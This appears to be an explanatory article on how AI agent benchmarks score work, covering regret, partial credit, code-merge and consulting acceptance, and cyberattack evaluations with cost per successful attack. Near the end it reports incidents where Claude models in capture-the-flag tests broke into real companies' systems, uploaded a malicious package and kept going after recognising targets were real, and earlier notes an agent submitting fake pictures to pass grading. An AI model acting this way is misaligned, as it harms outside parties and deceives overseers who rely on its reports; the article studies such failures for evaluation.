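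The value of a right answer matters just as much. Llama 4 Scout scores 0.439, far below the 0.609 of DeepSeek V4 Flash with reasoning, because it talks more and gets more penalties, but it also identifies the user's intent more often. If a right answer were worth 10 instead of 1, Scout would score 7.60 and DeepSeek 7.20. Scout moves ahead once a right answer is worth about 3.7. Someone choosing a film would probably agree with RegretBench's ranking, but someone transferring a pension might well prefer Scout. Ta and colleagues acknowledge that extra confirmation may be better when the stakes are high.

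In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) valued a correct medical diagnosis ten times as highly as a correct guess in an animal game. They tested several asking policies on a mixture of the two tasks, with different penalties per question. At a penalty of 0.05, always asking five questions was the best of the simple policies, with a score of 3.65. At 0.20, that policy scored −4.60, and asking nothing was best. Their own method, which estimates the value of each question before asking it, scored best at the three lowest penalties, but a simple policy scored better at the two highest. Every question carries the same penalty in their model, which they admit is a simplification, since a fifth question in a row probably annoys people more than the first.

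People seem to take the stakes into account when deciding whether to ask, though perhaps less than one might expect. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) asked 120 people how likely they would be to ask a question before following an instruction. In one scenario a mistake meant opening the wrong kitchen cabinet, and in another it meant breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. On a scale from 0 to 100, more serious mistakes raised the rating for asking by about 4.5 points, while making a clear instruction ambiguous raised it by about 20. The situations were imagined, and people might be more careful in real ones.

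A benchmark doesn't have to settle on one price. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, plot

correctness − α × number of clarifications

for a whole range of α, so readers can look up the result at the price that suits them. RegretBench could do the same with its existing data by publishing the reward at several token prices.

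### The planner and the simulated user

The planner's reward of 0.996 means that it almost always finds the right intent and loses at most about 0.004 to deductions. The smallest deduction for tokens alone among the models in the table is 0.099. The planner chooses questions from a list, whereas a model has to write them out, which probably explains most of the difference. If so, a model that asked one perfect question and always understood the reply would still have a regret of about 0.1, and no model that writes in sentences could reach zero. Unlike the planner, a model may also get a penalty for asking a useful question that isn't on the list or that the matching program interprets incorrectly.

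Another simplification is that the first answer ends the conversation. If the user can correct a wrong answer, asking first may waste time. When a request has two equally likely meanings, asking first always adds one exchange, while answering at once adds one only if the guess is wrong, or half the time. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested this on CondAmbigQA, a dataset that supplies nearly a quarter of RegretBench's question-answering requests. When the simulated user could make corrections, their method asked fewer questions and needed fewer clarifications in total, counting corrections. Answering first makes sense when a wrong answer wastes only a few seconds of reading, but not when the agent will have sent a payment before the user can correct it.

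The user's behaviour can also affect which model looks better. Qwen 3.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick have almost the same regret with the cooperative user, 0.430 and 0.431. With a simulated user who sometimes contradicts itself, Qwen's regret rises to 0.588 and Maverick's only to 0.499.

Simulated users behave differently from real people, which can make an agent look better or worse than it would with real people. Tang and colleagues had 19 people play the colleague in Ask2Decide, in 79 sessions with the same planning agent. When the agent proposed a wrong plan, people left out the fact that would have corrected it in 43% of their replies, often just saying that the plan was wrong. An ordinary simulated user left it out in 7%. The agent's first plan failed more often with the simulated user than with people (48.5% against 32.9%), but its final plan failed slightly less often (6.1% against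 7.6%). Ta and colleagues have yet to validate their simulated users against real ones.

Ask2Decide also avoids setting a penalty for each question, by limiting the number of messages and using minimax regret to calculate the value of each missing fact. That value is the smallest worst-case loss that an agent can guarantee without knowing whether the fact is true. In a candy-blending task, the records contain outdated prices for two ingredients. The correct glucose syrup price lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but doesn't change the best blend, so asking about it has no value. The correct maltose price changes the best blend, and not knowing it can cost 9.3% of the optimal profit.

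Models are not good at telling which facts matter. GPT-6.1 Sol, the best of the four models tested, asked for 39% of the facts that mattered and 27% of similar ones that didn't. Its average loss was 0.03 when it was given all the facts, but the loss on its first plan was 0.60 when it had to ask for them.

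## Consulting reports, code changes and freelance projects: scores checked against expert acceptance

Ask2Decide and RegretBench score results with a formula, but in most paid work a person judges the result. A client accepts a report or sends it back, and software maintainers accept or reject a proposed change. An employer needs a test score that predicts those decisions, or at least how much work will be left when the agent stops.

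### Seventy consulting tasks

Asthana, Saksena and Sahu (2026), in *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work*, gave three research agents 70 management-consulting tasks. Each task comes with two to four files and contains at least one trap, such as a footnote that contradicts the main text. Every report faces about 15 yes-or-no checks, and a former consultant grades five qualities, including the accuracy of the data and the soundness of the reasoning, from 0 to 3. The continuous score is

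score = ½ × V + ½ × 100 × (g / 3)

where V is the percentage of checks the report passes and g is its average grade. If any of the five grades is 0, the whole score is 0. A report counts as accepted if it has no grade of 0, g is at least 2.5 and V is at least 80%.

| Agent | Accepted reports | Mean score | Mean score without the zero rule | Reports with a grade of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-deep-research | 11 of 70 | 61.4 | 61.5 | 7 |
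| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9 of 70 | 52.6 | 57.1 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9 of 70 | 38.5 | 50.2 | 29 |

On 45 of the 70 tasks, none of the three reports met the acceptance rule. o3 had only two more accepted reports than the others, which is too small a difference to rank the agents by acceptance rate. The continuous score does separate them, and o3's lead of 22.9 points over Claude is too large to be due to chance.

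About half of that lead comes from the rule about zeros, and without it the gap is 11.3 points. Claude got 22 of its zeros for fabricated or seriously wrong data, so it seems fair to give those reports nothing. The seven o3 reports with a zero had zeros for all five qualities, so they score zero under either rule.

The score is a poor predictor of how many reports a client could use. Gemini scored 14 points higher than Claude, but experts accepted nine reports from each.

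### What 90.5% agreement means

Asthana and colleagues also cite a "concordance" of 90.5% between the continuous score and expert judgement as evidence that the score is a faithful summary. The appendix that gives this figure doesn't define it. It could be the share of reports on which the score and the experts agree about acceptance, which would be unimpressive. The rule rejected 181 of the 210 reports, so a grader who rejected everything without reading it would agree 86% of the time. The figure could also be the share of pairs in which both prefer the same report, which would be much better than the 50% expected by chance.

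Even then, it would show only that the score ranks reports correctly. An agent's report can be the best of three on a task even when all three are unusable. Some agreement is also inevitable, because the experts' own grades make up half of the score.

The acceptance rule has a similar weakness, because it is calculated from the checks and grades rather than decided separately by someone who had to use the report. Of the 59 reports that passed at least 80% of their checks, the rule accepted 29. It rejected another 13 that had grades of 2 ("adequate") or better for every quality but averaged less than 2.5. If real clients would have accepted those 13, the overall acceptance rate would be 20% instead of 14%.

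One of the tasks shows how acceptance and regret can differ. A clothing company has to choose between a fixed shipping contract for $9.9 million and the spot market, where the cost depends on the price of fuel. A policy file contains a placeholder price of $400 a ton, but the agent is supposed to look up the current price, which the task's designers put at about $620. At $400, the spot market seems to cost $8.19 million. At $620 it costs $9.97 million, so an agent that uses the placeholder recommends the wrong option, which costs $70,000 more than the contract.

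An expert would be right to reject that report, since its forecast is $1.8 million too low. But following its advice would cost the company only $72,000 more than the fixed contract, a regret of less than 1%. At $600 a ton, which is within the range the designers mention, the spot market would be cheaper and the careless agent's advice would be right. An agent with a bad method can therefore have low regret on a single decision by luck.

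### Code that passes tests and code that maintainers accept

The people who run an open-source software project, called maintainers, decide whether to merge a proposed change into the official code. Benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from these projects, instead count a change as correct if it passes automated tests.

METR (2025) compared test results with expert review on 18 tasks from two large software projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its changes, four of which had passed the tests, and judged that none could be merged as they were. They checked for code that didn't do its job, too few tests, poor documentation, bad formatting and other quality problems. They also estimated how long a person would need to repair each change. The original maintainers had taken an average of 78 minutes to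 do a task from scratch.

| | Four changes that passed the tests | Eleven changes that failed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Ready to merge | 0% | 0% |
| Share of the five requirements met | 35% | 17% |
| Estimated repair time | 26 minutes | 48 minutes |
| Work saved, before checking | 67% | 39% |

The second and last rows, and the 48 minutes, are derived from METR's figures. The rate of mergeable changes is zero in both columns, so it doesn't reflect the 22-minute difference in repair time. Partial credit puts the columns in the right order, but it understates the work saved because it weights documentation and formatting as heavily as working code. METR calls the repair times very rough, and four changes is a very small sample.

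In a larger study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR asked four maintainers from three projects to review 296 changes that five AI models had written for 95 problems from SWE-bench Verified. The reviewers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. They also reviewed 47 human changes that the projects had merged years earlier, and accepted 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a raw rate of 34% becomes 50%.

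After this correction, the merge rate was still 24 percentage points lower than the test pass rate on average. Roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged. Some had poor style, but some broke other code or failed to solve the problem. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) also found incorrect changes that passed all of the developers' tests.

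The correction is uncertain because it rests on only 47 human changes. The 68% could easily be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the corrected rate for the model with a raw rate of 34% anywhere from 62% down to 42%. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. The gap also ranged from 18 points at one project to 43 at another, so it depends a good deal on the reviewers.

METR also converted both results into 50% time horizons.

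| Model | Horizon by automated tests | Horizon by maintainers' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

GPT-5 ranks second on automated tests but is level with the oldest model on maintainers' decisions, mainly because of problems with its code quality. The horizons are uncertain because most of the tasks are similar in length, but a team choosing a model from the middle column could clearly have chosen badly.

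The comparison is harsh on the agents in that they had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor normally gets comments from a maintainer and revises the change. METR thinks better prompting or feedback could fix many of the problems.

### Would a graded review have predicted merging better?

The maintainers in the 2026 study also rated each change from 0% to 100% for its progress towards something they could merge. When METR counted 80% progress as a pass, the models' scores were again about half their test scores. The maintainers' ratings were therefore closer to the merge decisions than the test scores were, at least on average.

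That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the same person gave the rating and made the decision at the same time. The rating is also an unreliable guide to the decision. Maintainers rated about 85% of the human changes at 80% or higher but accepted only 68%, so they must have refused at least a fifth of the changes they considered nearly finished. It would be useful to test whether one maintainer's rating predicts another's decision, but METR's data don't allow this test for AI changes, because each change went to only one maintainer, even at the project with two.

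The newest model in the study dates from September 2025. *Are LLMs not getting better?*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that a constant merge rate fitted METR's results better than a rising one and concluded that models had not improved at programming for over a year. Five models are too few to support that conclusion, and some were not their makers' strongest. The post also notes that nobody had measured merge rates as carefully for later models.

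The closest thing to an update is a benchmark from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks written by maintainers of 36 projects, who also wrote the grading criteria. A change passes if it meets every criterion a maintainer would insist on. The score is a weighted average with a gate like Bank-World's, so a change that fails gets zero.

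In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest score, 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the hardest 50 tasks. Its results on the nested subsets imply a score of about 87% on the easiest 50. The model could therefore seem almost ready for production or nearly useless, depending on which third of the tasks one looked at.

In one task, the agent has to send all of a program's warnings through a single new function. Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and the old method for the other lines. The program prints the same text either way, but the warning could be split between two places if someone later changed the function. The maintainer found this unacceptable, so the change scores zero. The zero may well predict the merge decision correctly, but a maintainer could fix the lines in a minute or two.

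### Freelance projects and expert preferences

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on freelance work that clients paid for. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* lists 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis, worth more than $140,000 in total. People compare the agent's files with those of the professional who did the job. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's, as the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains.

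The index also rates agents by comparing their work with each other's, using the Elo scale from chess with human professionals fixed at 1,000. At launch in October 2025, the best agent was rated about 510, which means an expected score of about 6% against a professional. The rating is useful mainly for measuring progress among agents that complete almost no projects. At launch, their automation rates were all between 0.8% and 2.5%, or two to six projects out of 240.

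By July 2026 the automation rates were much higher. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese press report on the update, gives 16.1% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Fable 5 attempted only 218 of the projects before US export controls interrupted the test, but it would have scored 14.6% even if it had failed all the others. Part of the improvement came from the harness, in which a second agent criticised the work as a demanding client would and the first agent then revised it, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*.

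At these rates, the agents may not be cheaper than professionals. The budget limit per project was $150 for Fable 5 and $50 for the other models. If Fable 5 always spent the full amount, each accepted project cost about $930, compared with an average price of about $600 for a professional's work. On the same assumption, Opus 4.8 cost about $600 per accepted project. Finding the good results would add to these costs.

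That checking is hard to automate. In the index's tests, AI graders ranked the models in roughly the right order but overestimated GPT-5.5's automation rate almost threefold and Opus 4.8's by a factor of about 2.5. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake pictures of a 3D model, which a grader could discover only by opening the model itself. The index's projects that took people longer were not generally harder for agents, so a time horizon would not summarize these results well.

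The results from OpenAI's GDPval, introduced in September 2025, are much more favourable. It covers tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Experts in the occupation choose between an AI's work and a professional's without knowing which is which. Asthana and colleagues note that detailed rubrics guide these comparisons but don't replace them. At launch the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied in about 48% of comparisons. OpenAI reported 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

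GPT-5.4's successor, GPT-5.5, completed 6.3% of the Remote Labor Index's projects. The tasks are probably the main reason for the difference from GDPval. GDPval's tasks consist largely of documents, spreadsheets and slides, with all the necessary information supplied, while many of the freelance projects require 3D, audio or video software. The scoring can't explain most of the difference, since both tests compare an agent's work with a professional's.

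Even so, comparing an AI's work with a professional's doesn't measure whether the AI's work is usable. An expert might prefer the AI's work but reject both, or may prefer the professional's when the AI's would have been good enough.

### Counting the time for review and rework

OpenAI also estimated how much time the models would save. Its simplest realistic case is that a person gives the task to the model once, reviews the result and does the whole job again if the result is worse than a professional's:

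expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − w) × human time

where w is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties. For GPT-5, w was about 0.39. The model took about 4.5 minutes, the review 109 minutes and the job itself 404 minutes. The expected time is therefore about 360 minutes, and the work goes 1.12 times as fast as without AI. Comparing only the model's time with the person's would give a speed-up of 90.

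The formula gives no credit for work that almost succeeds. If repairing a failed result took half as long as starting again, the expected time would fall to about 237 minutes and the speed-up would be 1.7. With a win rate of 83% and the same review time, the speed-up would be 2.2 even without repairs. Assumptions about repair can therefore affect the speed-up almost as much as more than doubling the win rate.

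### What a near miss is worth

Suppose a finished job is worth v, and a person can repair the agent's near miss at cost r. If there is no other way to get the job done, the near miss is worth v − r, or nothing if the repair would cost more than the job is worth.

Usually, though, a person could do the whole job at some cost h. Someone also has to check the agent's work, at cost c, to find out whether it needs repair. Leaving out the price of running the agent, the savings are

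full pass: h − c

near miss: h − c − r

useless attempt: −c

The value of the job drops out, because it gets done in every case.

Suppose a job takes a person 80 minutes and checking an agent's attempt takes 10. Agent A passes half the time, and its failed attempts are useless. Agent B passes 20% of the time, but a person can always repair its failed attempts.

| Human time per job | Agent A | Agent B |
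|---|---|---|
| Repair takes 25 minutes | 50 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Repair takes 60 minutes | 50 minutes | 58 minutes |

B is much better when repairs are quick, although its success rate is less than half of A's. The two are equal when a repair takes 50 minutes. If a repair takes as long as starting again, near misses save no time, and the success rate alone determines which agent is better.

In the earlier ten-step job, fair partial credit was the share of a person's time that the agent saved. Here that share is 0.88 for a full pass, 0.56 for a near miss with a 25-minute repair, and −0.13 for a useless attempt.

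Suppose instead that checking takes 90 minutes, perhaps because the only way to check a long calculation is to repeat it. Checking then isn't worthwhile, because doing the job takes less time. An employer can only use the agent's results unchecked or not at all. Nobody finds and repairs the mistakes in near misses, so only full passes count. A is the better choice if an unnoticed mistake does the same harm in both cases, but it's possible that neither agent is good enough.

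Success rate is therefore the right measure for results that people will use without checking, or that would take at least as much work to repair as to redo. Partial credit suits work that someone will finish anyway, provided the weights reflect repair time. Regret measured in money is more informative when several results are usable but some are worth much more than others, as with the shipping contracts.

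### How well the scores predict actual use

Very little direct evidence shows which of these measures best predicts whether people will use an agent's work. None of the studies described here makes a full comparison, which would score the same attempts by success rate, partial credit and regret, give the work to people who need it, and record what those people used and how long they spent fixing it.

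METR's 2026 study comes closest to checking scores against expert acceptance, because it has test results, graded ratings and merge decisions for the same changes. But the merge decisions were hypothetical, since the maintainers were reviewing changes for problems their projects had already solved. The study also didn't measure regret. The consulting benchmark calculates acceptance from the same grades as its continuous score, so its acceptance rate isn't evidence that the score predicts anything outside the test.

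Some evidence suggests that a high general score is not enough to meet experts' standards. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, although two had the highest scores on Epoch's index of many benchmarks.

METR's 2025 trial of AI tools measured real work more directly. Experienced open-source developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. METR later tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from that trial, so we can see roughly what the repair estimates would have predicted. The average repair estimate was 42 minutes and the average job took 78, so the agent would save time only if writing instructions, waiting and checking took less than 36 minutes. The developers may well have spent more than that, though they were working alongside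 the AI instead of repairing a finished attempt. The agent's score of zero for mergeable changes would have been a better warning of the slowdown than its 38% test pass rate, but that score would also have been zero if the repairs had taken five minutes.

There is also a limit to how well any score could predict acceptance. Maintainers rejected about a third of the human-written changes that their own projects had previously merged. If much of this was due to differences between reviewers, even a perfect measure of a change's quality would often fail to predict their decisions. Repair time might be easier to predict, and it would be easy to collect, since a company could record how long its staff spend fixing each piece of an agent's work before they use it.

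## Cyberattack tests: partial progress, rare successes and the cost of failure

A government testing whether an agent could break into a company's network has a harder measurement problem than an employer judging an agent's work. The employer can repair or discard poor work, but one success in a hundred attempts may be enough for an attacker, and an agent that fails its task may still do damage along the way.

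### Steps completed and attacks completed

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, runs agents through simulated networks called cyber ranges. In one of these, The Last Ones, the agent attempts a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each run can use up to 100 million tokens. AISI records how many steps the agent completes and whether it completes all 32.

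AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first full completions in April 2026. AISI later tested two open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. It ran the GLM-5.2 tests alone and the Kimi K3 tests jointly with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The last column of the table can be calculated from the two before it, since a finished run counts as 32 steps.

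| Model | Average steps | Runs finished | Average steps in unfinished runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | none | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | none | 16 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 | 15 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | 22 | 3 of 10 | 18 |

Mythos Preview's unfinished runs got hardly any further than those of Opus 4.6. About four fifths of its six-step lead came from the three runs that finished. Kimi K3 averaged only one step more than Opus 4.6 but completed the attack once. With ten runs each, one completion against none could easily be luck.

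An agent that averages 16 of 32 steps might stop halfway in every run, or it might finish half its runs and achieve nothing in the others. The second kind of agent is far more dangerous, so the average is of little use without the number of completed runs.

Completions rose quickly after April. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. According to UK AISI / CAISI (2026), by the summer the strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps on The Last Ones, and the best completion records were 6 and 7 out of 10.

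These ranges are easier than many real targets because they have no active defenders and an agent is not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concludes only that such models can attack small, weakly defended networks once someone has given them access.

Success rates depend on the token budget as well as the model. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. With a limit of 10 million, every model's success rate would have been zero, and so would its pass@k for any number of attempts. The limit affects the step count less, because it still includes the early steps. On AISI's shorter security tasks, raising the limit from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million also lengthened the leading models' 80% time horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14.

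### Did partial progress give early warning?

The main argument for partial credit in these tests is that it can register progress before any agent completes an attack. In *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on ten capture-the-flag challenges, in which the agent has to break into a practice machine and find a piece of secret text, the flag. The researchers divided each challenge into checkpoints based on published solutions and ran each model three times.

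GPT-5.1 Codex Max reached 35% of the checkpoints on average, compared with 22% for the next best model and 5% for the weakest. In preliminary tests, no agent captured the final flag in any of the ten challenges, so a pass/fail score would have shown no difference between the models.

The checkpoints were clear enough for people to mark consistently. Two of four raters marked each of 60 logs, and their average agreement was 0.78 on Cohen's kappa, a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Al-Kaswan and colleagues then had one model summarise each log and another, the judge, mark the summary. The best of 12 combinations reached a kappa of 0.72 with the human raters, though this is probably slightly too high because they used the same comparison to choose the best combination. When Grok 4.1 Fast wrote the summaries, all four judges agreed with people less often than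 expected by chance, so a bad summary can make the marking unreliable whichever model is the judge.

High agreement shows that people can tell whether an agent reached a checkpoint, but not that checkpoints predict completed attacks. In April 2026, Al-Kaswan and colleagues concluded that agents were still far from carrying out attacks reliably from start to finish. That same month, AISI reported that Mythos Preview had completed a 32-step attack. The most important of many differences between the two tests is probably the choice of models. Al-Kaswan and colleagues excluded any that cost more than $10 per million output tokens, so their partial-credit scores couldn't give warning about those models. They also stopped every run after 60 actions, and GPT-5.1 Codex Max used 57 on average.

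AISI's results are a better test of the early-warning argument, and they partly support it. Opus 4.6, released in February, got halfway through The Last Ones, but its success rate was zero. Its step count was a reason to expect completions eventually, but it did not show that they were only two months away.

Predicting the date would have required knowing which steps were hard. If every step were equally hard, an agent that averaged 16 steps would finish about 22% of its runs, and one that averaged 22 steps would finish 46%. The actual figures were 0% and 30%, which suggests that a few difficult steps stop many runs. An agent that learns to get past them could go from no completions to several with little warning.

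GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that step counts can't show whether a model lacks the skill for a particular step or the ability to keep a long plan going. A failure on Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment, was also hard to interpret. In April, Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of the range, so its failure revealed little about its ability to attack the equipment. The newer version of Mythos Preview finished the range a month later.

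A percentage can also make an agent seem closer to a full attack than it is. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, gives an agent 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome and records how far it gets in exploiting each. Kimi K3 scored 32% but never achieved the most serious outcome, which is running code of its choice on the target. The leading models achieved that for about 20 of the 41 flaws. UK AISI and CAISI publish the number of tasks on which each model reached each milestone, which is much more useful than the percentage.

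### Expected cost per success

An attacker who fails can often try again. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead*, by a company that builds security tests for AI developers, therefore recommends reporting the cost per success described earlier. If attempts are independent, cost c each and succeed with probability p, an attacker needs 1/p of them on average, so

expected cost per success = c / p

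AISI's runs of up to 50 million tokens on shorter tasks cost about $10 each on average. At that price and a 2% success rate, an attacker would need 50 attempts on average, costing $500. Half of such attackers would succeed within 35 attempts, for $350 or less, while one in twenty would still not have succeeded after spending about $1,480.

At $10 per attempt, an agent with a 2% success rate spends an average of $500 per successful attack, which many criminals can afford. An attack is worth attempting if it brings in more than it costs, and whether it does depends on the price of each attempt as well as the success rate. If the price fell to 10 cents, the success rate would still be 2%, but a successful attack would cost $5 on average.

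*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to compare models with each other and with a human expert. It calls the lowest cost for a problem the frontier. The measured cost is infinite when a model never succeeds, which is correct if the true probability of success is zero but wrong if the test was too short. An agent with a true success rate of 7% fails ten times in a row about half the time. A run of The Last Ones with Opus 4.6 cost AISI roughly $85, so at that rate a completed attack would cost about $1,200. Irregular therefore recommends stating how much the testers spent before they gave up.

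Ranking tasks by success rate can also give the wrong order for cost per success. In Irregular's own tests, a model succeeded at a cryptography challenge in 1.7% of runs and at a network attack in 4.16%. A run cost $3.81 for the challenge and $40.18 for the attack, so each success cost an average of $224 for the challenge and $965 for the attack.

These cost estimates can be extremely rough. A success rate of 4.16% could come from one success in 24 runs. If it did, the 95% interval for the true rate would run from about 0.1% to 21%, and the expected cost of a success would be anywhere from $190 to $38,000. Reporting an interval is even more important for the cost of a rare success than for the success rate.

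The token limit for each attempt also affects the cost per success. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, this cost first falls as the limit rises, because very short runs almost never succeed, and then rises as hopeless runs continue for longer. AISI gives the example of a model whose success rate rises from 5% with 2 million tokens to 30% with 50 million. If every run used its full budget, the longer runs would cost 25 times as much and succeed six times as often, so each success would cost about four times as much. An attacker who can retry freely might therefore prefer short runs, despite their lower success rate. On The Last Ones, the attacker would need long runs because short ones never finish.

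### When retries are neither free nor independent

The $500 figure assumes that a failed attempt leaves everything as it was. In practice, it may alert the defenders, who can then close the route. Suppose each failure has a probability d of ending the attacker's chances against that target. The probability of ever succeeding is then

p / [p + (1 − p) × d]

With p = 2%, this is 29% when d = 5% and 9% when d = 20%. An attacker who could retry without limit would eventually succeed.

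But the expected cost per success is still $500. With d = 5%, the attacker makes 14.5 attempts on average before succeeding or losing access, which costs $145 per target, and dividing that by the 0.29 chance of success gives $500. Cost per success is therefore a fair guide to the danger from criminals who move on to another company when they are shut out, but a poor guide to the danger for one well-defended target, where the probability of success within the first few attempts matters more. Irregular makes the same distinction, and adds that a failed attack on a sensitive target can have legal or political consequences, which the formula leaves out.

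The other weak assumption is that attempts are independent. Suppose the agent succeeds 4% of the time on half the targets and never on the rest, which averages to 2%. An attacker who picks a new target at random for each attempt still pays an average of $500 per success. But one who wants to get into a particular company pays $250 on average if it is vulnerable, and if it isn't, will never get in however much they spend.

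Real agents behave somewhat like this. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) reports that the outcomes of repeated runs are systematically not independent. It also cites the τ-bench result that GPT-4o passed 61% of attempts at shop tasks and passed 25% of the tasks in all eight attempts. If every task had the same 61% chance of success, GPT-4o would have passed only 2% of them all eight times. It must be nearly certain to pass some tasks, so it fails the others more often than the average suggests.

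### One success or no disasters

If an attacker can retry, the relevant figures for misuse are pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, and the cost of those attempts. At a success rate of 30% per attempt, which Mythos Preview had in April, an attacker has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts.

For accidents, pass^k is the better measure because the user relies on every run. But it counts all failures equally, even though a user who can tolerate many small mistakes could be ruined by a single large one.

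To measure the size of the worst failures, testers need another metric, the average loss in the worst few percent of cases, known in finance as expected shortfall. For the worst 5% of 1,000 runs, this is the average of the 50 largest losses. The table applies it to the three purchasing agents described earlier, assuming their ten purchases are typical.

| Agent | Success rate | Mean regret | Mean regret in the worst 10% of purchases |
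|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | $19.40 | $21 |
| B | 70% | $7.50 | $25 |
| C | 90% | $90.00 | $900 |

A different agent ranks first on each of the three measures. A has the smallest average loss in its worst 5% of purchases because it always overpays by about $20. C's average loss in its worst 5% is also $900, because it loses that much on one purchase in ten.

If C made its $900 mistake only once in a hundred purchases, its mean regret would be $9, close to B's $7.50. Its average loss in the worst 5% of purchases would still be $180, compared with $25 for B. A person who could not afford to lose $900 should take this difference into account, but a company that makes thousands of small purchases might reasonably ignore it, since its total bill depends on the mean.

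Tail loss takes many runs to estimate, as does mean regret when large mistakes are rare. For example, the worst 5% of 20 runs is a single run.

### Harm on the way to the flag

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models entered real companies' systems during capture-the-flag tests. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. The incidents involved seven runs, four of them by Claude Opus 4.7 against the same company.

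Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used credentials leaked from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. The run ended when the session timed out. In another incident, an internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application, later concluded from the evidence that the target was real and stopped.

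Neither run ended with the flag, so both score zero when measured by success rate. A model that had reached no outside system would also score zero. If Mythos 5 had found the flag after the upload, it would have scored 1, with nothing deducted for the damage.

Partial credit could be even more misleading. Anthropic considers it plausible but not certain that the designers intended the malicious package to be the solution inside the simulation. A checklist based on that solution could have given Mythos 5 credit for the step that harmed outsiders.

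According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), the Opus 4.7 runs did the most serious damage. The model extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. In all four runs, it continued after recognising that the system was real. Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September, it had concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly.

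Such behaviour can be very rare overall but common in particular circumstances. The July review found six harmful runs among 141,006 (about one in 23,500), a rate too low for ordinary tests to detect. But when Anthropic recreated elements of the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 behaved this way about 30% of the time. To estimate tail loss, testers therefore need to look for the conditions that produce bad failures, because repeating ordinary tasks would take far too long.

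Anthropic has since added a capture-the-flag task with no legitimate solution to its pre-release tests. The usual score would reward misconduct on this task, because a model can capture the flag only by breaking the rules. Regret scores the task correctly if the tester assigns a value to the harm. The reference policy is to stop and report the problem, so a model that does this has zero regret, while one that attacks an outside company has regret at least as large as the value of the damage.

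### Weighting failures by severity

Some benchmarks take a step towards this by giving more weight to the parts of a task that matter most. Khanal and colleagues' 396-task benchmark divides each task into three to six subtasks, weighted by how critical they are. In one programming task, finding the cause of a slow database query is worth 0.25, fixing it 0.35, keeping the data intact 0.20 and passing the tests 0.20.

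An agent that corrupts the data but does everything else would score 0.80, while one that correctly diagnoses the problem and changes nothing would score at most 0.45. Many companies would prefer the second agent.

Because partial credit can't go below zero, as noted earlier, a severity-weighted score has to subtract harm as well:

score = value of the completed work − sum of the severities of all harmful actions

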